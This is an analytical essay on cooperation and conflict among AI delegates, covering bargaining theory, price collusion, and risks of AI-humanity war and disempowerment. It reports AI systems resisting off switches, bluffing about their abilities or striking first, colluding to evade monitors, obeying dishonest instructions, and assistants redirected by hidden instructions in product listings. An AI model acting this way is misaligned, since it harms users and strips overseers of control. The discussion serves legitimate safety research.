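They define collective alignment for the delegates but also apply it to the principals. To see how the other losses add up, let $w_*$ be the highest average payoff available and $w_0$ the average in the worst equilibrium between perfectly skilled delegates. Let $w_\epsilon$ be the worst average that delegates with their actual skill might produce, and $C$ their collective capability. If each delegate has exactly its principal's payoffs, the main theorem reduces to

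$$w_* - w \le (w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1-C)(w_* - w_0),$$

where $w$ is the average the principals actually get. The first term is the loss from poor individual skill and the second is the loss from failing to cooperate. With perfectly skilled cars and $C = 0$, the first term is 0 and the second is 1. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, so it sorts the losses but doesn't predict how large they will be.

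When AI delegates fail to cooperate, the losses can be very large even if the people they act for want nearly the same thing. In Kaushik Basu's traveler's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. If both name 100, both get 100. But a loyal delegate who expects the other to name 100 would name 99 and get 101. The other would then do better with 98, and so on down to 2, which is the only equilibrium. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind, almost the whole possible gain can be lost even when the delegates are perfectly loyal and skilled and the parties' preferences are almost identical.

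The capability test raises individual capability directly but collective capability only in part. Sourbut and colleagues include communication, commitments, norms and institutions in collective capability, and better reasoning doesn't create institutions such as courts.

General capability doesn't guarantee loyalty, since the delegate has to know what its principal wants. Someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things and be unable to list them all.

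### Cheaper bargaining

The case for optimism comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining took little time, effort or money. Suppose a factory earns 100 from a process whose smoke costs each of 50 neighbours 3, or 150 in total. If the factory has the right to pollute, each neighbour could pay it 2.4 to stop. The factory would get 120 and each neighbour would save 0.6. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the smoke also stops, because the factory can't afford to buy their consent.

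Now suppose organizing the deal costs each neighbour 2. Each must also pay the factory at least 2, so stopping the smoke costs them more than putting up with it. Delegates that could organize the same deal for 0.02 per neighbour would make it worthwhile again.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to cut the costs of searching, communicating and writing contracts. An agent can also negotiate with many people at once and start much earlier than a person would bother to, for example in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027. Obadia (2026) makes a similar forecast in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British public research agency, and imagines agents as people's "faithful representatives".

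Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, imagines in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* a delivery truck approaching a street where a child has asthma. The family's AI agent quotes a price for diesel fumes, and the truck's agent either pays it or takes another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the other agents drop their prices to clear the road. A city could then replace blanket bans with millions of small bargains.

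### What cheap bargaining still needs

Coase's argument requires clear rights, enforceable agreements, and parties who know enough about each other to find a price. In the factory example, the neighbours pay 120 if the factory holds the right and nothing if they hold it. If the law is unclear, the delegates have to settle who holds the right before they can bargain about smoke. Krier accepts that a society has to choose these starting rights collectively and proposes starting with existing law, but states that dispute a border may have no law that both accept.

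Krier also accepts that the truck's payment depends on a court that can make its owner pay. Money deposited in advance could replace the court for small deals, but rulers are harder to bind because no higher authority can enforce their promises. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would make cheating riskier for them. This helps only if voters, judges or rivals can punish what the audits find. He also doesn't expect bargaining to stop someone who intends to release a pathogen, and he considers that the state's job.

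Private information hinders cooperation even with good courts. Suppose a developer needs the consent of ten homeowners. Krier suggests that the owners privately enter their minimum prices, and that software combine these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer with the same payment for everyone. He argues that exaggerating would then risk the deal without increasing anyone's payment. But an owner whose minimum sets the common price can increase everyone's payment by exaggerating. If nine owners would accept 5 and one would accept 6, the common price is 6 and the group asks for 60. By entering 9, the last owner raises the total to 90, and if the project is worth 100 to the developer, every owner gets 9. A more capable AI delegate would be better at judging how much to exaggerate.

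Krier's other remedy is to tax owners on the price they claim, which would discourage exaggeration if someone had the authority to collect the tax. He also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. A buyer could use one to prove they have enough money, but a family would find it much harder to prove how badly they want a quiet street.

Making bargaining easier can also create new dilemmas. If every job applicant's agent sends 50 applications instead of 5, no applicant gains an advantage and employers have ten times as many to read. Shahidi and colleagues cite evidence of such congestion and leave open whether AI agents will make people better off overall. One remedy they discuss is to charge for each message, which would restore some of the restraint that was lost when agents made messages easy to send.

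### Choosing a tougher delegate

A principal may gain by choosing a delegate whose goals differ from its own. Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that an extortionist can make threats more believable by hiring thugs who enjoy violence. Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) studies a commercial version in which the owners of competing firms decide how to reward their managers.

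Suppose two firms sell the same product, the price is 130 minus their total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. Each owner can pay its manager partly for sales instead of profit, which leads the manager to produce more. A rival that knows about the contract will produce less to avoid driving the price down further.

| Managers' instructions | Output of A and B | Price | Profit of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
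| Both maximize profit | 30 and 30 | 70 | 900 and 900 |
| Only A's manager gets the best aggressive contract | 45 and 22.5 | 62.5 | 1,012.5 and 506.25 |
| Both owners choose their best contract | 36 and 36 | 58 | 648 and 648 |

The owners end up in something like a prisoner's dilemma, although their customers benefit from the lower price. More capable managers would not help the owners, because the managers already follow their contracts perfectly. In bargaining, the same tactic can produce the incompatible commitments described earlier, with each side's delegate unable to back down.

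The tactic works only if the rival can see the contract and believes the owner won't secretly change it. AI delegates could make this easier, since a principal might be able to show a rival the delegate's instructions or code. Showing them would also make cooperative instructions easier to trust.

Delegation has the opposite effect when firms set prices instead of quantities. Fershtman and Judd find that owners then make their managers less aggressive than a profit-maximizer would be. *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) likewise finds that price-setting firms behave more like colluders, which benefits the owners at their customers' expense.

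### Experiments with delegation

Delegating can help a group by stopping its members from changing their minds. Huynh and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that people who delegate to artificial agents reach the target more often in the collective-risk game described above. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that delegation works as a commitment in such experiments. Someone who has handed over the decision can't get angry and stop contributing when another player contributes too little.

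If that explanation is right, the benefit comes from removing an option rather than from better reasoning. But a delegate with a fixed plan can't make up a small shortfall, which was a problem for the Gemini groups that missed their target by 2 units.

Delegation can also make people less honest. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, people earned money according to the die rolls they reported. They cheated more when a machine reported for them, especially if they could give it a general goal such as making more profit instead of telling it exactly what to report. Language models also obeyed openly dishonest instructions more often than human delegates did.

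This matters for agreements that rely on people's reluctance to lie. In the earlier stag hunt, B could rely on a message only if no more than half of those planning to hunt hare lied. If delegation raised the share who lied from 40 to 60 percent, B would no longer rely on the message and would hunt hare.

Many people may not want to delegate fully. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared AI advisors, coaches and delegates in negotiations between several parties. Its results suggest that people prefer an advisor, even though handing over the whole negotiation may earn them more. Participants may have wanted to keep control, or they may have doubted the AI's ability, since the researchers deliberately did not tell them how well it performed.

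*Choose Your Agent* also suggests that full delegation may produce a larger total gain because people who make the decisions themselves give up some of that gain to make the division more equal. But if they value equality for its own sake, a delegate that maximizes the total is not being loyal to them.

### Pricing algorithms that cooperate against customers

Delegates that cooperate well can harm people outside the agreement. If the two firms in the example each cut their output from 30 to 22.5, the price would rise from 70 to 85 and each would earn 1,012.5 instead of 900. The firms would gain 225 between them, while their customers would lose 787.5.

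Each firm could earn more for one round by secretly producing extra. The threat of returning to normal competition prevents this if the chance of another round is at least 53 percent, according to the grim-trigger formula. Pricing software that checks a rival's prices many times a day easily meets this condition and detects a breach almost immediately.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning algorithms in a simulated market could learn by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level, without exchanging messages or being told to collude. When one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer later found that pricing agents built on language models also set prices above the competitive level, and that seemingly harmless changes to their instructions affected how high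 the prices went.

Some evidence comes from real markets too. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Profit margins rose at stations that adopted it and had competitors nearby. Where two stations shared a local market, margins rose only if both had adopted it. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in their pricing, so they may have misclassified some.

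Customers could use delegates of their own. Shahidi and colleagues expect these delegates to compare offers with little effort and resist marketing tricks, which would lower prices where firms profit from customers' mistakes. They also expect firms to respond by making prices harder to compare. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that people can still choose the outcome by shaping the institutions in which agents deal with one another.

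### Can the delegate ask in time?

An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its overseer wants. In a Center on Long-Term Risk series, Clifton and colleagues ask when such systems might still start an "unendorsed" conflict, meaning one that their overseers would have rejected on reflection when they deployed the systems. Intent alignment does not prevent conflicts that the overseers do want.

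Clifton and colleagues argue that two things must go wrong for loyal systems to start a conflict their overseers don't endorse. First, the systems must either lack some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand what their overseers want. Second, consulting the overseers must fail to prevent the mistake.

A misunderstanding about how bad a war would be is enough to meet the first condition. In the earlier example with private information, where B was equally likely to have high or low costs, A did best to make the risky demand if it would lose 10 from a war, but the safe one if it would lose 40. Suppose A's delegate believes its overseer would lose 10 when the true figure is 40. It will make the risky demand, which leads to war half the time, although its overseer would have told it to make the safe one. The delegate would have avoided this mistake if it had first asked its overseer how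 bad a war would be.

But the delegate may not have time to ask. In the earlier first-strike example, whoever attacked first won with probability 0.65. Suppose war now reduces each side's payoff by 20 instead of 10. To A's overseer, an even split is worth 50, attacking first is worth 45, and being attacked is worth 15. If B attacks with probability $q$ while A's delegate waits for an answer, waiting is worth $50 - 35q$. Waiting is better than attacking at once only if $q$ is below 1/7, or about 14 percent.

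If the risk of attack is 10 percent every ten minutes, A's delegate should wait for an answer that takes ten minutes but not for one that takes twenty, because by then the risk will have reached 19 percent. B's delegate faces the same choice, and if it knows A's won't wait, it has more reason to attack first. Two loyal delegates could therefore start a war that both overseers would have called off. The overseers could forbid any attack without their approval, but each would be taking a risk unless it could check that the other had done the same.

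Delegates in a commitment race have a similar reason not to stop and ask. Clifton and colleagues therefore suggest writing a manual for overseers on how to keep loyal systems from locking in bad commitments. They think researchers should leave some questions to capable, loyal AI assistants, which could do the research much faster. But the assistants' advice would come too late for a system that had already made a binding commitment.

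Developers can also test for the skills and habits a delegate needs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that cooperation failures could be catastrophic even among aligned agents. It recommends testing specific properties, such as whether an agent keeps commitments when breaking them would benefit it, rather than running more prisoner's dilemmas. But an agent that keeps its word when breaking it would benefit its principal is less obedient than one that doesn't, so principals would have to want that property in their own delegates.

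## Cooperation between agents of unequal capability

In the capability test, every party's reasoning improves at once. If only one party improves, it may stop needing the other's cooperation, and some philosophers have thought that justice would then place no limits on how it treats the other.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. Everyone therefore has a reason to accept rules that protect everyone. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a case without this equality, in which rational creatures living among us were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought that ordinary humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them nothing as a matter of justice, and that they could own only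 what we let them keep.

David Gauthier gave the modern version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which derives morality from agreements that benefit everyone who makes them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view holds that rationality requires people to keep a beneficial agreement when they are among other rational people. Gauthier accepted that such a morality leaves out animals and people too disabled to contribute. But to stop the strong from profiting from threats, he required bargaining to start from what each person would have if nobody had bettered themselves at that person's expense. He argued that people would not willingly keep terms that began in coercion. This requirement protects the weak only if the strong need their willing cooperation.

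The usual reply is that justice does not depend on bargaining power. A newborn baby can't resist or repay anyone, but killing one is still a grave wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts contractualists such as John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon, who start from a commitment to rules that people can justify to one another, with Gauthier, who starts from self-interest. Rawls still described justice as arising among people of roughly similar powers, and critics have asked where this leaves people who depend on others. The reply seems right about what the strong owe the weak, but it gives a strong agent that doesn't care about justice no reason to comply.

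### How outside options divide the gains

An outside option is what a party gets if there is no deal. Suppose two parties can produce 100 together and split the gain from agreeing equally. If their outside options are $d_S$ for the stronger and $d_W$ for the weaker, the weaker party gets

$$d_W + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - d_S - d_W) = \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - d_S + d_W).$$

The table keeps the weaker party's option at 10.

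| Stronger party's option | Gain from agreeing | Stronger gets | Weaker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 80 | 10 | 85 | 15 |
| 90 | 0 | 90 | 10 |

The outcome in every row is efficient, since the two sides always end up with 100 between them. Yet the weaker party loses four fifths of its income without any failure of cooperation, so solving the cooperation problem can still leave people badly treated.

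The weaker party loses more if the stronger one can also harm it. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 and share the gains from a deal equally. Without a deal, the stronger would get 80 and the weaker 10, so they split the total 85–15. If the stronger party could reduce the weaker party's 10 to 0, the split becomes 90–10, even if the stronger party never carries out the threat.

Capability may also increase the total, but that helps the weaker party only if its contribution grows. If the total rises to 1,000 and the stronger party could get 800 alone, the weaker party gets 105. If the stronger party could get 980 alone, the weaker party gets 15, the same as when the total was 100.

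### Does the stronger party always gain by trading?

Economists argue that even an agent that is better at everything should trade. Suppose an AI system can make 100 computer parts or 100 meals in an hour, while a person can make one part or ten meals. To make a meal, the AI system gives up one part, but the person gives up only a tenth of a part, so the person has a comparative advantage in cooking despite being worse at it. If they trade ten meals for five parts, the person gets five parts for an hour's work instead of one, and the AI system gives up five parts for the meals instead of ten.

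The argument depends on property being secure. Suppose the AI system could use the person's kitchen and electricity to make 20 more parts an hour, while trading for meals saves it only five. If the person owns the kitchen and a court protects that ownership, the AI system could rent it for ten parts an hour, and both would be better off. Without a court, the AI system could take the kitchen and leave the person with nothing to sell.

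Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee the weaker party a minimum income. If the AI system learns to cook 500 meals an hour, it gives up only a fifth of a part to cook each meal, so the person can earn at most two parts an hour. That is still better than making parts alone, but it isn't enough if the person needs three to live. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives the example of horses and mules in the United States, whose numbers fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

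The economics writer Noah Smith argues that there may still be well-paid jobs for most people, because the total amount of AI is limited and AI systems will be busy with the work where they are worth most. This is possible as long as computing stays scarce. But Smith notes that if people or AI systems can turn energy into more computing, it could be profitable to starve humans and use the energy they live on for computing instead.

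### Rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property. They argue that humanity and an AI system with different goals would otherwise face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first. With enforceable contracts, the two sides could make many small trades, and whichever side attacked would lose all later trades.

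Suppose each round of trade is worth 100 to the AI system, on top of the 3,000 it gets from peace, and the chance of another round is 95 percent. Trade is then worth 100/0.05 = 2,000 in total, so peace with trade is worth 5,000, the same as a successful surprise attack. If what humans offer halves in value, peace is worth only 4,000 and the AI system does better by attacking. More valuable trade would make peace worth more than a surprise attack, but it would turn the dilemma into a stag hunt, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting.

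Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AI systems, which may not need anything from humans. Their proposal therefore applies only while AI systems still benefit from trade with humans. Rights could also shorten that period, because an AI system that can buy its own data centres and robots depends less on that trade. A contract protects humans only if a court can enforce it against a party that may be much more capable than the court.

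### A model of dependence on humans

Mohseni asks when humans would be better off than before AI, even if AI systems did not care about them. In the model, humans and an AI system divide one unit of resources. Humans need a share $x_h$ to live as well as they did before AI. This share shrinks as AI makes resources more productive. For example, if AI makes them four times as productive, $x_h$ is 25 percent. Without human help, the AI system can produce only a fraction $\theta$ of its full output, so $\theta$ measures its independence.

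An AI system that refuses to deal keeps all the resources but produces only $\theta$ of what it could. It will therefore give up at most $1-\theta$ of the resources in exchange for human help, and humans can come out ahead only if

$$x_h < 1 - \theta.$$

The AI system must also be willing to give humans enough to go on working. At $\theta = 0.6$, it would give up as much as 40 percent, which is enough. At $\theta = 0.8$, it would give up at most 20 percent, which is less than they need. An AI system that produces twice as much gains twice as much from a deal, but also twice as much from refusing one. Capability therefore cancels out of this condition, which depends instead on whether the system still needs humans.

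Humans may not get a good deal even when one exists. An AI system with nearly all the bargaining power would give them only enough to keep them working or what they could get if talks failed, whichever is more. Both amounts can be less than humans had before AI, because they might lose land or energy if talks failed. Gauthier's rule against profiting from threats would exclude such a bargain, but nothing in the model enforces that rule.

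Humans could also gain leverage if they could damage the AI system. If it needs nothing from them, they must be able to destroy more than 25 percent of its output to secure 25 percent of the resources. The ability to destroy 30 units would be enough if its full output were 100 units, but not if it were 1,000.

Once the AI system is fully independent and no longer fears humans, they can stay better off than before only if it cares about them. The model gives their welfare a weight $\alpha$ in its decisions and its own goal a weight of $1-\alpha$. With $x_h$ at 25 percent, the required weights are:

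| AI output per unit of resources | Minimum weight under any bargaining rule | Weight needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

How we measure the two payoffs affects the exact numbers but not the rise towards 1. That rise depends on an assumption Mohseni calls "insatiable goals", which means that extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI system compared with their value to humans. If AI instead made resources more productive for humans as fast as it improved its own output, the last column would stay at 0.40.

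The pessimistic conclusion would also fail if new tasks that need humans kept appearing, so that $\theta$ never got close to 1. Mohseni also agrees that an AI system could leave humans as well off as before if it can get what it wants without taking anything from them. The main result follows closely from the premise that an uncaring AI system gives only what it must. The prediction that humans will lose their leverage rests on further assumptions, which Mohseni defends but does not prove.

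### When stronger agents bargain with weaker ones

Current AI systems still depend on people, but some already bargain better than others. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate the prices of real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Compared with deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, weaker models facing DeepSeek-R1 paid about 1 to 2 percent more as buyers and received about 7 to 14 percent less as sellers. These percentages are based on average dollar amounts, so the most expensive items affect them most.

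The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's model did. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by as much as 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

Some of the weaker agents' losses came from mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12 percent of cases, compared with less than 2 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers revealed their budget and then paid more than the retail price. Better reasoning should prevent such mistakes, but a stronger opponent could still have an advantage. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that exploitative patterns in negotiation persist even as models become more capable.

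*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a market simulation built by Microsoft researchers, tested another way for users of weak agents to lose money. AI assistants bought from AI agents representing businesses, and some businesses added fake awards or hidden instructions to their descriptions. These tricks almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

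Every type of assistant, however capable, was biased towards the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time, so a business could win customers by answering quickly instead of charging less. Bansal and colleagues compared markets that each ran on one type of assistant, so their results don't show how much a strong agent would take from a weak one in direct bargaining.

These simulations had no human users who could notice a bad deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, without further help. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. Everyone had Claude Opus 4.5 in two of them, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

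For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are 12 or 13 percent of the average price of about $20. Opus users also made about two more deals each. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. The deals were not random, though, so the price differences may partly reflect Opus finding better opportunities. Telling agents to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

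Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, and Opus users rated theirs at 4.05, on a scale where 4 was neutral. But of the 28 people who had each model in one of the mixed markets, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. The sample is too small to tell whether people had a weak preference for Opus or none. Participants could also compare all four sets of results before ranking them. In an ordinary market, the bike's owner would see only the $38, which would make the loss harder to notice.

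Giving everyone the same model might not equalize results either. In the *Choose Your Agent* experiment, the model's proposals created more joint value than people's own proposals, but people who used the model as an advisor or coach often changed or ignored its proposals.

### What could protect weaker parties

Weaker parties can gain leverage by bargaining together. Suppose a stronger party with an outside option of 80 needs help from only one of two identical workers, who would each get 10 without a deal, and that a deal creates a gain of 10. If the workers compete, one will offer to work for barely more than 10. If they bargain as a group, they can claim half the gain and share it. But each would gain by secretly undercutting the other, so the group needs its own way to enforce the agreement. A group that controls a scarce resource, such as chips, has more leverage, but Mohseni points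 out that this leverage belongs to those who control the resource and may not help everyone else.

Competition among stronger parties also helps the weaker one. If two parties with outside options of 80 both want the same worker, they can bid the worker's pay up to 20, compared with 15 when there is only one bidder. If their outside options are 90, they would bid no more than the 10 the worker already has. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) found in bargaining experiments that every model did worse as a buyer when the seller had a monopoly. AI systems that are copies of one model might not compete, and even separate systems can learn to keep prices high, as the pricing algorithms described earlier did.

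A law that regulates only the deal can hurt the weaker party. If it guarantees the weaker party 25 of the 100, a stronger party with an outside option of 80 will walk away, because the deal would leave it only 75. The weaker party then gets only its own outside option of 10. A tax that takes 15 from the stronger party and gives it to the weaker one, whether or not they make a deal, changes their outside options to 65 and 25. Splitting the remaining gain of 10 equally gives the weaker party 30.

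Governments can impose such rules on people who use unequal agents, because the state is stronger than either user. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) points out that people may differ in how many agents they have as well as in how good those agents are. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses giving everyone access to a basic agent, or using credentials to match agents of similar ability, but says an easy solution is unlikely. It also argues that agents could reduce online platforms' power over their users, so people with modest agents might still be better off than they are now.

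Law protects humans less once AI systems no longer need them. The economist Robin Hanson argued that humans could live on income from their property as long as everyone accepted the same law. Mohseni replies that someone must enforce that law after humans have lost their leverage. If another AI system enforces it, humans depend on whether that system cares about them. Binding promises would help, and humans are more likely to get good terms if they build the means of enforcing those promises while they can still halt AI development.

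A stronger agent's values can lead it to protect weaker agents that have nothing to offer, as Hume expected human kindness to do. But an AI system that shares resources has less left to expand with than one that keeps everything. Suppose caring systems leave humans 25 percent of their resources, and AI variants spread in proportion to what they keep. In Mohseni's model, uncaring variants then spread unless monitors take at least 25 percent of their resources on average. If monitors catch 60 percent of uncaring variants and take half of what each has, the average penalty is 30 percent and the caring systems survive.

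That protection can fail if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because fewer monitors report uncaring variants as those variants spread. With these numbers, uncaring variants die out if they start below one sixth of the population and take over if they start above it. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

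## Where catastrophic risk from many AI agents falls

Many AI agents could cause a catastrophe by failing to cooperate, but they could also cause one by cooperating well at everyone else's expense. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three kinds of failure:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together.
- Conflict: agents with partly different goals end up with an inefficient outcome, such as a war, a lawsuit or an overfished lake.
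- Collusion: agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete or to check one another.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse. Their conflict category combines misperception, which better reasoning mostly removes, with commitment problems, which it hardly affects. We therefore have to look at the cause of each scenario separately to judge whether general capability would solve it.

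### Clashing conventions and falling markets

In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues had two language models choose how cars should make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one model on American rules, which call for moving to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which call for moving to the left. These models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

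One message between the cars would solve this problem. The danger remains where agents have no time to exchange messages, or don't realize they need to agree on anything. Such failures could kill people on a road, but capable agents have a chance to talk when a problem lasts longer than a few seconds.

On May 6, 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading ran at almost eight times the previous day's volume. Hammond and colleagues treat this flash crash as a case of unstable feedback rather than miscoordination, because the trading programs had no common goal. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary market imbalances, but did not cause it.

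Feedback can turn a small shock into a large one. If every 1 percent fall in price triggers sales that lower it by another 0.5 percent, an initial 1 percent fall grows to about 2 percent. If the sales lower it by 0.9 percent instead, the total fall is about 10 percent. A program that better predicts other programs' sales has a reason to sell sooner, so better reasoning won't necessarily calm the market. Regulators can require trading pauses, like the one in 2010, that stop everyone at once.

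### War between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model of war to humanity and AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. He considers only systems with roughly human-level power, because much stronger ones would have little reason to bargain.

The two sides might disagree about who would win. They have never fought before, tests of AI ability don't show how likely either side is to win, and biological weapons may do nothing to software. Goldstein accepts that these facts could leave both sides equally unsure without making them disagree. But the two sides may also analyse evidence differently, and human leaders may assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools.

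Suppose humans and an AI system are in a dispute over stakes worth 100, a war would destroy 20 of that, and the humans are certain they would win. They expect 80 from war, so they will concede at most 20. If the AI system puts its own chances above 25 percent, it expects more than 20 from fighting, so no deal suits both. Better reasoning would correct the humans' overconfidence, but it would not remove the AI system's motive to bluff, and bluffs are harder to detect when nobody can measure the system's real abilities.

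An AI system that is growing more capable would also find it hard to commit to restraint. AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and systems that help build their successors could speed this up. Humanity might attack while it could still win, and an AI system that expected this might attack first. Under Powell's condition, if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, patient sides will fight over a sudden drop of more than 25 percentage points in one side's chance of winning. A jump in AI ability that cut humanity's chance of winning by 30 points at once would meet that condition, but six separate drops of 5 points would not. This supports Goldstein's proposal to limit how fast AI systems improve.

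Some compromises between humans and AI systems would themselves shift power. If AI systems accepted an off switch, humans could later use it to demand more, and if humans allowed some self-improvement, the improved systems could also demand more. Better forecasts would only make both sides more aware of this commitment problem, and wars caused by such problems have tended to be the deadliest.

A war might also be hard to limit once it started. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein models the choice of whether to limit the war as a stag hunt. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore limit the war if it thinks the other is more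 than 50 percent likely to do so.

Goldstein calls this a commitment problem, but neither side gains by breaking a limit that the other keeps, so each mainly needs assurance that the other will keep it. Capable enemies could agree on new limits, for example by publishing a list that pairs each human city with a computing centre. Announcements alone might not convince either side, because a side planning total war would still want the other to hold back.

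Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a state of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, or a place in existing democracies. He also proposes building AI systems so different from one another that they struggle to act together. That would weaken them in a war, but it could also mean that no one could make a peace with humanity that all the AI systems would keep.

### Companies that outgrow their owners

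Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes how humanity could die out without any single person or AI system causing it. "Multipolar" means that several AI-enabled powers exist at once. In his main story, companies automate their management to keep up with rivals. They trade with one another faster than regulators can follow, and eventually form a "production web" that needs no humans. People enjoy cheap goods for a while, but the companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

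Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to avoid falling behind. The story ends the same way each time because whoever slows down loses out to competitors. Countries with strict regulations also have to loosen them or lose business. Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down one AI system may not be enough, and that people may also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

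Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study that reproduced this problem on a small scale. Groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time. Newer models might do better, but they would still have an incentive to take too much.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the systems in Critch's story are misaligned. He argued that an automated chief executive that served its shareholders would warn them about the oxygen and work as hard to protect it as to build factories. Critch answered that each board might tell its chief executive to stop checking in, because check-ins slow the company down, while wanting every other board to keep them. This is a prisoner's dilemma between boards, and a loyal system would obey the instruction.

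Christiano also doubted that companies would gain much by ignoring human needs. He estimated that someone who saved 95 percent of their income while everyone else saved 99 percent would lose about half their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is only about 31 percent. People who saved 25 percent, roughly today's global rate, would see their share fall to about a thousandth of its original size, but they would still be ten times richer than before and could live well as long as nobody took what they owned.

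Christiano seems right about the end of the story, which requires systems that knowingly let their owners die. Critch's reply is more convincing about the beginning, when each board gives up a little control and disaster still seems remote. Loyal systems could explain the dilemma to the boards, but someone would still have to enforce a limit. The researcher Carl Shulman argued that a few governments could do this, since they control a large share of the world economy and their leaders would not want to die either. He added that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks.

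### Losing influence without a war

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control even if no AI system tried to seize it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, that reason weakens. Losing influence in one area can also cause people to lose it in others. For example, companies that no longer need employees can use their wealth to lobby for laws that favour automation.

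Suppose a government gets 80 of every 100 units of revenue from taxes on wages. A strike that halves wages costs it 40. If automated companies come to supply 90 units and wage taxes only 10, the same strike costs it 5. Citizens might still be able to vote, but they would have less to withhold if the government ignored the result.

People might also lose the skills they need to take back control. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine radiology departments where junior doctors learn from scans that an AI system has already marked, while senior doctors get out of practice. The doctors catch fewer of the system's errors, and the system then learns from their approval.

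Gradual disempowerment can be efficient, since a government and its automated suppliers may both get what they want. As in the earlier model of dependence on humans, the weaker side loses because the stronger side no longer needs it. Better reasoning could help people foresee this while they still had leverage, but it would also make AI systems better replacements for them.

### Agents that cooperate too well

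Collusion does not fit the earlier ordering of problems, because the agents solve their own cooperation problem and the harm falls on others. Pricing programs that collude to keep prices high are a mild case. Collusion is more dangerous when it affects safety. Developers often plan to have some AI systems check others, and Hammond and colleagues warn that such schemes may fail if the systems learn to collude without our knowledge.

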